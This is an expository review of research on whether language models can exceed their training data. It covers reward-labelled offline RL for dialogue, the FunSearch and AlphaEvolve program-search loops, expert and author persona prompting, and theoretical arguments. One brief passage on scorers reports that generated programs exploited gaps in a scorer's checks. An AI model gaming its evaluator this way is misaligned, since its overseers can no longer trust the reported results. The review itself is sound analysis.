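*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the Decision Transformer's method to replies in conversations such as customer service. A model first learned to imitate the human agents and then generated many replies. A program gave each reply a 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the human agent had said, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned a model with these grades as labels and always requested a 1 when generating replies.

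On one of the three datasets, 32.1% of the new replies earned a 1, compared with 27.6% before. Every training reply with that label had earned a 1, so the new replies did much worse than the training examples they were meant to match. Several replies may suit a conversation, but the grade depends on which one the agent chose, and the model can only partly predict that choice, much like an unseen card.

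This grade can't show whether a model has surpassed the people it learned from, because it measures how closely a reply matches the human one. A better reply with a different meaning would score lower than the human reply. People also rated 100 examples for relevance on a scale of 1 to 3, and the labelled model averaged 2.85, up from 2.62. The results don't include a relevance rating for the human replies.

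Sodhi and colleagues also tried Quark, a 2022 method that sorts rewards into groups, gives each group its own token and requests the top one. Unlike the Decision Transformer, Quark has the model write new text after each round, scores that text and trains on it. In their test, the two methods were about equal at first, but Quark was ahead by the fifth round. As with the upside-down agents, the extra improvement came from new data, which gave the top label more examples.

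### Whether poor text is worth keeping

With unlimited data and perfect learning, labelling the bad text would have the same effect as deleting it, since the model would learn the distribution of good text either way. Bad text can help only because real data are limited and it shares vocabulary, grammar and facts with good text.

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with filtering. Their filter removed documents with poor average scores, and they trained the model repeatedly on the rest until it had processed as many tokens as the other models. Labelling reduced offensive text and personal information in the output more than filtering did, but filtering produced tidier code.

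For models trained on ordinary text, labelling did less damage to other abilities than filtering did. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the models meant to avoid personal information averaged 72.5 with labels, 71.4 with filtering and 72.1 with ordinary training. The models meant to avoid offensive text averaged 71.4 with labels, 71.0 with filtering and 72.1 with ordinary training. These gaps are small, and repeated runs varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Filtering did better for code, where it was the only method to match ordinary training when models had 100 attempts at each programming problem.

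The comparison isn't entirely fair to filtering, because the labels applied to sentences and lines while the filter kept or removed whole documents. The filter therefore discarded good sentences in bad documents and kept bad sentences in good ones. Some of the benefit of labelling may come from labelling smaller pieces of text rather than from training on the bad text.

Gao and colleagues got a similar result using websites as labels. Training on the best 70% of a larger collection gave an average of 56.0%, compared with 56.7% from labelling. But their data had already been through the same quality filter, so there was little left for a second pass to remove.

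In the dialogue experiments, the answer depended on the amount of data. Sodhi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all the graded replies, with their labels, and another on only the replies graded 1. They did this with 20% of the available replies and again with 80%.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Best replies only (20% / 80% of data) | All replies, labelled (20% / 80% of data) |
|---|---|---|---|
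| ABCD | 27.6% | 28.1% / 30.7% | 29.9% / 32.1% |
| MultiWoz | 13.0% | 15.0% / 17.9% | 17.0% / 17.1% |
| TaskMaster-3 | 44.6% | 43.1% / 45.3% | 43.6% / 46.0% |

With less data, labelling beat training on the best replies alone on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. With more data, it did better on two and worse on one. This agrees with the Decision Transformer's advantage on Atari, where data were also scarce. A larger model gained less from the poor replies, reaching 33.4% on ABCD with labels and 33.1% with the best replies alone.

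## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which ask for a better program each round

The language models in the previous section learned their quality labels in training. A user can get a similar effect without further training by showing a model a few examples in order of quality and asking for a better one. Google DeepMind built two systems on this idea, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. In both, a language model writes programs, and an external scorer runs each one and measures the result.

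Both systems have produced mathematical objects better than any previously known, and therefore better than any in the models' training data. Most of the gain seems to come from scoring many attempts and building on the best ones. It is harder to tell how much asking for a better program adds, because nobody has removed that request while keeping everything else the same.

### The next version of a program

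Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch's loop:

1. A database stores every program that ran correctly, along with its score.
2. The software draws two programs, favouring high scores and short code, and labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1.
3. It puts both into a prompt and adds the first line of version 2, with nothing after it.
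4. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
5. The scorer runs the new program. If it works, it goes into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The prompt contains no scores, so the version numbers serve as the quality label. Programmers usually write a version 2 to improve on version 1, so the likeliest continuation is probably a slightly better program. This asks for much less than prompting a Decision Transformer with five times the best score in its data. Better programs are added to later prompts, which raises the target, as happens with upside-down agents, but the model itself never changes. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), whose FunSearch experiments cost about $10, adds an explicit instruction to improve on the earlier versions.

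As with the ten-part pies, keeping each improvement means far fewer attempts are needed. If a program needs 15 changes in a row and the model gets the next one right in one attempt out of 100, the loop needs about 1,500 attempts instead of 10^30. This works only if every change raises the score. If the score stayed at zero until the program was finished, there would be no way to tell which changes to keep.

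### A cap set with 512 points

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In n dimensions, a point is a list of n numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every position, their numbers are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

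Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the program themselves. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model only had to write the function that assigns priorities, and the score was the size of the finished set. The first version gave every point the same priority.

The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 of them, according to a table in *X-evolve* (2025). FunSearch found one with 512. The experiments used about a million samples from Codey, a fairly fast and simple coding model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of reaching 512 at least once.

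Nobody had found a cap set of that size before, so the model could not have copied one from its training text. That makes the result clearer than those from the design problems, where researchers had withheld the best known examples from the model.

*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) shows how to build FunSearch's 512-point set, up to a change of coordinates, from Hill's cap, a famous set of 112 points in six dimensions. The construction copies 16 of Hill's points eight times each and the other 96 four times each, which gives 8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512 points. In hindsight, the record can be described as a recombination of known parts. FunSearch was never given Hill's cap or a method for combining smaller sets, although both may have been in its language model's training data.

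As of November 2026, 512 was still the largest known size in eight dimensions. Holden, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has since built a set of 1,104 points in nine dimensions, where the previous record was 1,082. It contains two copies of FunSearch's 512-point set plus 80 other points.

### Multiplying matrices with AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changed one short function at a time. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole files of code and used stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Its prompts contain several earlier programs with their scores, the current program, and a request for a new idea to improve it. The model outputs edits to the code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

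One test for AlphaEvolve was to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in schools uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers.

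The record of 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices had stood for 56 years among methods that work for ordinary numbers and can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. An earlier AI system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes, though it only matched the best known method for 3 × 3 matrices. Its 48-multiplication method used complex numbers, but *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* describes a version that does not need them and works wherever division by 2 is possible.

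The language models started with a standard optimisation program and improved it through 15 successive changes. The improved program then found the record-breaking 48-multiplication method by numerical search, so the models did not write out the method themselves.

AlphaEvolve also raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

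### Newer records

Other systems have since beaten several of AlphaEvolve's results. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) lists the best scores as of September 2026 on three of AlphaEvolve's problems.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles in a square (total of their radii) | 2.6340 | 2.6359 | 2.6360, Hill Sampling |
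| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.21, Hyra |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.380876, TTT-Discover |

Hill Sampling is a much simpler loop. It shows the model only the best program so far, samples up to 512 edits, keeps the best result and repeats. With an open model of about 20 billion parameters, it set its circle-packing record in under five hours on eight GPUs. It beat the previous published result by only about eight billionths, so there may be little room left for improvement on this problem.

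Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush reported in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (November 2026) that teams of AI agents had improved well-known quantum algorithms. Formal verification, in which software checks a proof that a program is correct, helped rule out faulty answers. According to passages quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), the agents cut the computing resources needed for one fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8 and made a common routine 290 times faster.

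### Optimisation by prompting

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used a similar loop without programs. They showed the model up to 20 of the best earlier solutions with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and asked for a new one with the highest score possible. The model made eight attempts per round.

One of their tests directly demonstrates extrapolation. GPT-4 had to find two hidden numbers, w and b, that define a straight line. It saw only previously tried pairs and how badly each fitted the data, starting with five random pairs in which both numbers were between 10 and 20. When the answer was w = 15 and b = 14, GPT-4 found it after trying an average of 17 different pairs. When the answer was w = 36 and b = −1, far outside the starting range, it still found the answer but needed an average of 116.

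If the error fell as b went from 7 to 6 to 5, GPT-4 would often try 4 next. Each step goes only slightly beyond the examples, and the scorer checks it before the next one. The earlier recipe with 350 grams of butter went far beyond the data in one step, without any check on the result.

The main application was to find an instruction that helps a language model solve school mathematics problems. With the well-known human-written instruction "Let's think step by step", the model answered 71.8% of problems correctly. The loop began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60%. By round 107, after up to about 850 attempts, it had found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%.

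Combining good instructions without scoring the results would have been unreliable here. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with the instruction that scored 71.8%, scored only 49.4%. Without a scorer, it would have been hard to predict that the combined instruction would do worse than both of the others.

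Yang and colleagues also varied the order of the examples. Listing them from worst to best gave better final results, and sooner, than listing them from best to worst or at random. They suggest that models are influenced most by whatever comes last in the prompt. If so, the order helps because the model imitates the best examples more closely, which is filtering, rather than because it continues the upward trend.

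### How much the request adds

Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's components one at a time and tested each reduced version on matrix multiplication. Results got clearly worse when they used only a small language model, left out background information about the problem, or gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the improved ones. The last two changes also worsened results on the kissing number problem.

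The model that always received the starting program was still asked to improve it, so the request alone can't explain AlphaEvolve's results. The same is true of repeated sampling in Beck and colleagues' experiments. For circle packing, the prompt named AlphaEvolve's score as the target, but only versions that built on the best program so far reached the top scores. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared prompting alone with the loop on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with 64 attempts per run. Prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts, while the loop kept improving.

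Sampling widely can still work well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. One method samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Independent programs | Random earlier programs shown |
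|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | 2.6340 | 2.63586 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower is better) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Novikov and colleagues give an earlier record for eight of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve beat all eight records, independent sampling beat two of them, and a method that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs beat three. So a scorer and enough attempts can sometimes beat the best known example without ranking earlier programs. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more hints from experts, so we can't credit its whole lead to the loop.

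Beck and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the request itself. For circle packing, they removed the prompt that named the target, along with its hints and the starting program, and Hill Sampling still reached the same top score. On Erdős' problem, removing the prompt and starting program made the results much worse. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched its published circle-packing result in three out of three runs with its usual prompt but in only one out of three with a plainer one. The usual prompt contained expert advice as well as a call to beat the record, so the advice may explain the difference.

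These results suggest that asking for a better program contributes little compared with the scorer and the improved programs in the prompt. There is less agreement about how much history the model needs. FunSearch did better with two earlier programs than with one. In Beck and colleagues' tests on Erdős' problem, showing several good programs did worse than showing only the best. By contrast, *CoEvoP&R* (2026), which applied such a loop to computer chip layout, found that reducing the history to the best candidate and a single score lost part of the gain.

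Small comparisons like these can mislead. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods on five tasks and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst after one run was the best after forty.

A stronger language model helps in some settings and not others. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results weren't very sensitive to the choice of model, and the mathematicians who spent $10 saw no benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve did benefit from larger models. A stronger model also helped Yang and colleagues' loop search for the shortest route through 50 points, where GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best possible and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer.

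This kind of search is also judged by its best output rather than its average. Beck and colleagues adjusted the model during the search to score higher, which often raised its average but lowered its best result. Temperature had a similar effect on Erdős' problem, where always taking the most probable token gave the best average but a temperature of 1 gave the best single program. ChessFormer needed low temperatures because every move counted towards its rating, but a loop that keeps only its best attempt can produce thousands of bad ones without harming the result.

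### What the scorer has to measure

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the scorer is fast and gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and when people can isolate the part of the program that needs improving. Novikov and colleagues leave tasks that require manual experiments out of AlphaEvolve's scope.

How people formulate a problem can matter more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Every method they tested then reached 0.3482, a gain more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier record. People made that change, and such work can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions.

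A loop like this favors any program that scores highly, including one that exploits a mistake in the scorer. Beck and colleagues had to add checks to their scorer after programs exploited gaps in the original checks. A cap set leaves little room for this, because a computer can count its points and check every possible line. The problems on which language models have beaten every known example are ones like this, where software can measure quality reliably.

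## Prompting a language model to write as an expert or a named author

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly prompt a language model for better programs and measure each result. Most people who want better work from a chatbot ask for it without measuring the results, often by giving the model a role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" or "Write this in the style of Han Kang". Researchers call this role a persona.

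In controlled tests, prompting a model to answer as an expert usually made its answers more detailed but had little effect on how often they were correct. Models imitated a named author's style poorly when given only a prompt, and much better after further training on the author's books. With that training, the model beat human writers who were also imitating the author.

### What a persona can change

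A persona prompt adds words to a model's input without changing the model. Like a quality label, these words change the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing.

Suppose a model answers a question about heart failure in the style of a patient leaflet 60% of the time, a textbook 30% and a hospital guideline 10%. Suppose also that the words "as a cardiologist" precede a textbook passage twice as often as a leaflet, and a guideline ten times as often. If the prompt includes those words, multiplying each share by its relative frequency gives weights of 60, 60 and 100, so the guideline's share rises from 10% to 45%. The share of any kind of text that the model can't write stays at zero.

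On this account, a persona selects among abilities the model already has, so it should help most when the model would otherwise perform below its ability. Karvonen's chess model fits this, since adding the skill vector helped far more when games began with random moves, which made the players look weak.

Developers train chatbots to give good answers by default, so prompting them with a persona leaves less room for improvement. A base model, trained only to continue general text, has no such default and might benefit more from a persona. The persona experiments below don't test this because they all used models trained to follow instructions.

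### Factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on nine open models, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of school and professional knowledge. Of the personas, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or boss. Compared with asking the question alone, no persona significantly improved accuracy, most made no significant difference, and some lowered it.

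Personas matched to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, did better than personas from other fields by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zheng and colleagues also picked the best persona for each question after seeing the answers, which raised accuracy significantly. But this gives the model up to 162 attempts at a question with four options. Even if personas only changed the model's guesses at random, at least one guess would usually be right. Methods that chose the persona in advance did little better than picking one at random, which suggests that much of the apparent gain was luck.

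*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites other research with similar findings, including a 2025 Wharton report by Basil and colleagues, *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*. It also cites *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), which found that models given expert personas performed worse on tasks that require recalling knowledge and better on tasks that depend more on how developers have trained the model to behave.

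*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat more favourable results. It tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in all. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. When prompted to answer as an expert in the question's particular area, it improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. When Gemma-2-27B was prompted to answer as a narrow specialist, it got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

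So an expert persona can raise accuracy for some models on some tasks, but it isn't a dependable way to do so.

### Raising the claimed level

Claiming a higher level of skill in the prompt may improve performance only up to a point. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) varied the age that the prompt claimed for the model, Vicuna-13B. In each game, the model had ten turns to discover the average payouts of two slot machines. It played 2,000 games at each age with each of six wordings of the prompt. Its rewards rose with claimed age from 2 to 20, then showed no significant change up to 60.

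In another test, ChatGPT described 196 car models as if it were people of different ages, and an image-recognition program tried to match the descriptions to photographs. The program was correct about 4% of the time with descriptions written as a 2-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those written as a 20-year-old.

A prompt can evidently make a model perform far below its ability, so the improvement from age 2 to age 20 may only mean that the prompt held the model back less. Performance may have levelled off after 20 because the model had reached its normal ability, or because it was imitating adults, who don't keep getting better at such games either.

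Salewski and colleagues also gave Vicuna-13B questions from MMLU. It did best when it played an expert in the exact subject, next best as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated field. As Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out, the study has no comparison without a persona. The right expert persona may therefore have scored higher only because the wrong ones made the model do worse than it would with no persona. The neutral personas, such as "average student", can't replace the missing comparison, because they also suggest limited ability.

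Luz de Araujo and colleagues did include that comparison. They tried six levels of education, from "uneducated" to "graduate level", and three degrees of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. To measure whether performance followed the claimed level, they compared every pair of levels:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

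A τ of 1 means that results improved with every step up in the claimed level, and a τ near 0 means there was no consistent relation. Higher levels sometimes helped, but across many tasks the effect was inconsistent or negligible.

τ can be high even if accuracy improves only across the lower education levels. Six levels make 15 pairs. Suppose accuracy rises up to high-school level and then stays flat, so the order of the top three levels is random. The other 12 pairs are all in the expected order, so τ averages 12/15, or 0.8, even though claiming a degree gives no higher accuracy than claiming a high-school education.

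The two studies come closest of these experiments to testing the effect of claimed skill, but neither is a sound test of whether claiming greater skill in the prompt can make a model surpass its training data. Neither asked a model to answer as the world's best mathematician or as someone better than any human. Their questions also have fixed, known answers, so a perfect score would only match the answer key.

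### Depth, clarity and instructions

Personas have a clearer effect on longer answers. Ji and colleagues collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, then wrote each request with and without the role. Eight models answered both versions, each in a conversation of three to five turns with a simulated user.

A language model graded the answers for expert depth, using checklists that covered areas including trade-offs and unusual cases. Software checked whether the answers followed explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on a particular word. The table gives results for five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

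| Model | Change in expert depth with a persona | Change in obeying explicit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

The average gain in depth remained after the researchers controlled for answer length, and when they used judge models from three other companies. The results for correctness varied with the judge model, so the study gives no firm evidence of a change in accuracy.

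The most convincing example for the selection account is a user's request for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" raised the answer's depth score from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The new answer warned that the usual treatment with large amounts of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury. The four added words contain no medical information, so this information must already have been in the model but left out of the first answer.

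The decline in instruction-following is harder to explain, because playing a role doesn't require the model to ignore a word limit. Perhaps the model follows the conventions of the expert's usual documents instead of the user's rules. Ji and colleagues found the largest declines on rules about the answer's content and smaller ones on rules about its outer format. This is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

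In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different drawback. They had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions about medicine, law, finance and other fields, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score each answer out of five on six qualities.

| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
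| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Detailed expert role chosen for the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The answers became deeper but less clear, while accuracy barely changed. The detailed roles scored slightly higher when people wanted advice (4.40 compared with 4.38) and lower when people wanted a concept explained (4.32 compared with 4.44). The detailed roles also produced longer answers with more specialist terms, and a judge may mistake some of that for expertise.

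Other effects have little to do with skill. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. A favourite colour has no bearing on ability, so selecting a level of expertise can't explain the fall. Part of it may be due to formatting, since the researchers' software looked for answers written in particular patterns.

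### Imitating 50 acclaimed authors

Asking a model to write as a named author is more specific than asking it to write as an expert, and often more ambitious. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They had people and language models write passages of up to 450 words in each author's style.

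The human participants were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each passage they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o:

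1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a summary of what happens in each excerpt.
3. The copy learned to produce the excerpt from its summary and the author's name.
4. It then wrote a new passage from the same kind of summary that the human writers had received. The real passage behind that summary was left out of the fine-tuning.

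Readers saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. They either chose the better written passage or compared both with the author's original and chose the one closer in style. The 28 writers also served as expert judges, but never judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of readers choosing the AI passage by the odds of them choosing the human one. Because readers had to choose one of the two, this ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, since (0.74/0.26)² is about 8.1. The third column of the table converts all four results this way.

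| AI passages, judged by trained writers | Odds ratio | Share of individual choices for AI | Share of majority votes for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 28% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 17% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 62% |

The last column comes from *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). The paper almost certainly reports the same experiment rather than a replication, because the numbers of writers, authors, judges and passages all match, as does the ethics approval number. It counts a majority vote of three experts for each pair of passages, which tends to exaggerate a preference. For example, if three independent readers each have a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, the majority will choose it about 62% of the time. The paper mainly adds interviews with 21 of the writers,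 some of whom said they had lost confidence in their own judgment.

General readers rated the prompted models more favorably. In the first version of the study, 131 general readers had no clear preference on style (an odds ratio of 0.86) and slightly preferred the AI's writing quality (1.55). In a later version, 516 general readers preferred the quality of the fine-tuned models' writing much more strongly, choosing it about 70% of the time (an odds ratio of 5.42).

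The general readers' judgments are a weak measure of literary quality, though, because they agreed with one another only a little more than expected by chance. The trained writers agreed far more often. One general reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, even though he was known for writing very long sentences.

#### Why the prompt fell short

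Prompting GPT-4o with 20 excerpts was not enough, even though it had probably been trained on a good deal of these authors' work. Under the selection account, one might have expected the prompt to suffice. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompting, the trained writers tended to reject passages that the detector rated as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, the link largely disappeared.

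In the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon describes the prompted writing as generic, with stock metaphors and over-explained emotions. These habits are more typical of the assistant than of any of the 50 authors. A model may therefore be able to write in a style that prompting can't make it produce.

Fine-tuning may also have taught the models things they didn't know. It used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts did, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models learned something new or got better at using what they already knew. The amount of text doesn't seem to have mattered much among the fine-tuned models, which didn't imitate authors with more published work noticeably better. That is also a reason to doubt Dhillon's suggestion that the model struggled with Tony Tulathimutte partly because he has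 written fewer books.

The prompted models all date from 2024, and newer ones may follow an author's style better from a prompt alone.

#### Imitators, not authors

The fine-tuned models beat other imitators. A writer who spends an afternoon recreating a passage by Han Kang is unlikely to write it as well as Han Kang did, and may also write worse than they would in their own voice. The best source in the fine-tuning data is the author, and the best example is the author's best passage, but the models did not compete against either. The original passage appeared only in the style test, where readers used it as the standard for judging the two imitations.

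The fine-tuning results also rest on only 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model, with three human passages paired with each. In the first version of the study, readers preferred the AI's writing quality for 23 of the 30 authors, but the preference was statistically significant for only ten. The summaries supplied the events and much of the imagery, so the models didn't have to invent a story or sustain one beyond a page.

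Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they left the authors out of the contest because judges might have recognised the original passages or found them online. Unpublished pages by the same authors would avoid that problem and couldn't have been in the models' training data.

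## Arguments about asking for an author better than any in the data

None of the persona experiments asked a model to write as someone better than everyone in its training data. People have argued about such requests since at least 2023, mostly by reasoning about how prediction works. There are good reasons to think a model can learn more than any single author knew, but the argument that a prompt can get the model to use that knowledge is weaker, because no training example shows what should follow a request for an author who has never existed.

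### A person who doesn't exist

In March 2023 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether a model that learns to predict human text could do more than match people. Sutskever thought it could. If the network is smart enough, a user can ask it, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" The network might be able to extrapolate how such a person would behave even if no such person exists.

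Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever replied that it would come from data about ordinary people. He argued that to predict people's words well, a network has to learn what produces those words, including thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then guess what someone with a new set of characteristics would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

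This reply covers two requests. One is to recombine traits that the data already contain, such as one writer's patience and another's ear for dialogue. The other, which Sutskever also had in mind, is to extrapolate to a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. Evidence that models can combine facts or traits from different people therefore only weakly supports the claim that they can extrapolate in this way.

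In a later interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever suggested that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in real use. He wasn't discussing requests to answer as an imaginary genius would, but few requests depend more on generalisation.

### Predicting text and writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting what people write can require abilities that people lack. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list might have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model reads 8,633 first, so to predict what comes next it has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can multiply them instantly, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product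 in a reasonable time.

Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction long after the model has surpassed the writer's skill. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed how much follows from this. One saw no reason to think that a network of any realistic size could predict that well. Another objected to Yudkowsky's statement that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, since human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation can't produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated.

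He is right about that narrow claim. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a 2025 web page from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument "in principle" and treats as a separate question whether current designs, training methods and data are good enough.

But skill at predicting doesn't automatically show in what a model writes. A model might know a novelist's habits well enough to predict the next cliché. If it continues the novel, it will write that cliché, because anything better would be a worse prediction. Yudkowsky's argument makes it plausible that a model has more ability than its sources, and Sutskever's prompt is meant to get the model to use that ability when it writes.

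The model's own writing can also work against the prompt. One commenter described an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that every token a model generates takes the text slightly further from anything people wrote, so errors build up. A model's imitation of a great writer could drift in a similar way. Suppose that, given the prompt, the model is equally likely to be continuing a great writer's text or an ordinary writer's, and that 10% of the great writer's paragraphs contain a cliché, compared with 50% of the ordinary writer's. If the model then writes a paragraph with a cliché, the probability that the writer is great falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%, so the next paragraph will probably be worse.

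Other commenters replied that a model can go back and correct its mistakes, as people do. Models now write long proofs that computers have checked, so errors needn't accumulate when software can point them out, but no software reliably points out dull paragraphs.

### How an imitator can beat people

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) defines four standards for outperforming people, based on how far answers are from the truth.

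| Standard | The model's error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average of everyone's errors |
| Medium | the error of everyone's average answer |
| Strong | the error of the most accurate person |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever comes closest on each question |

The strong standard is close to transcendence, since it compares the model with the best source. The super-strong standard is more like beating the best example, since it compares the model on each question with whoever answered that question best.

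Cunningham describes five mechanisms. Two of them, averaging out noise and answering each question as a specialist would, can meet the first three standards. They correspond to the majority voting and skill selection described earlier. Meeting the super-strong standard requires one of the other three, which Cunningham calls interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge.

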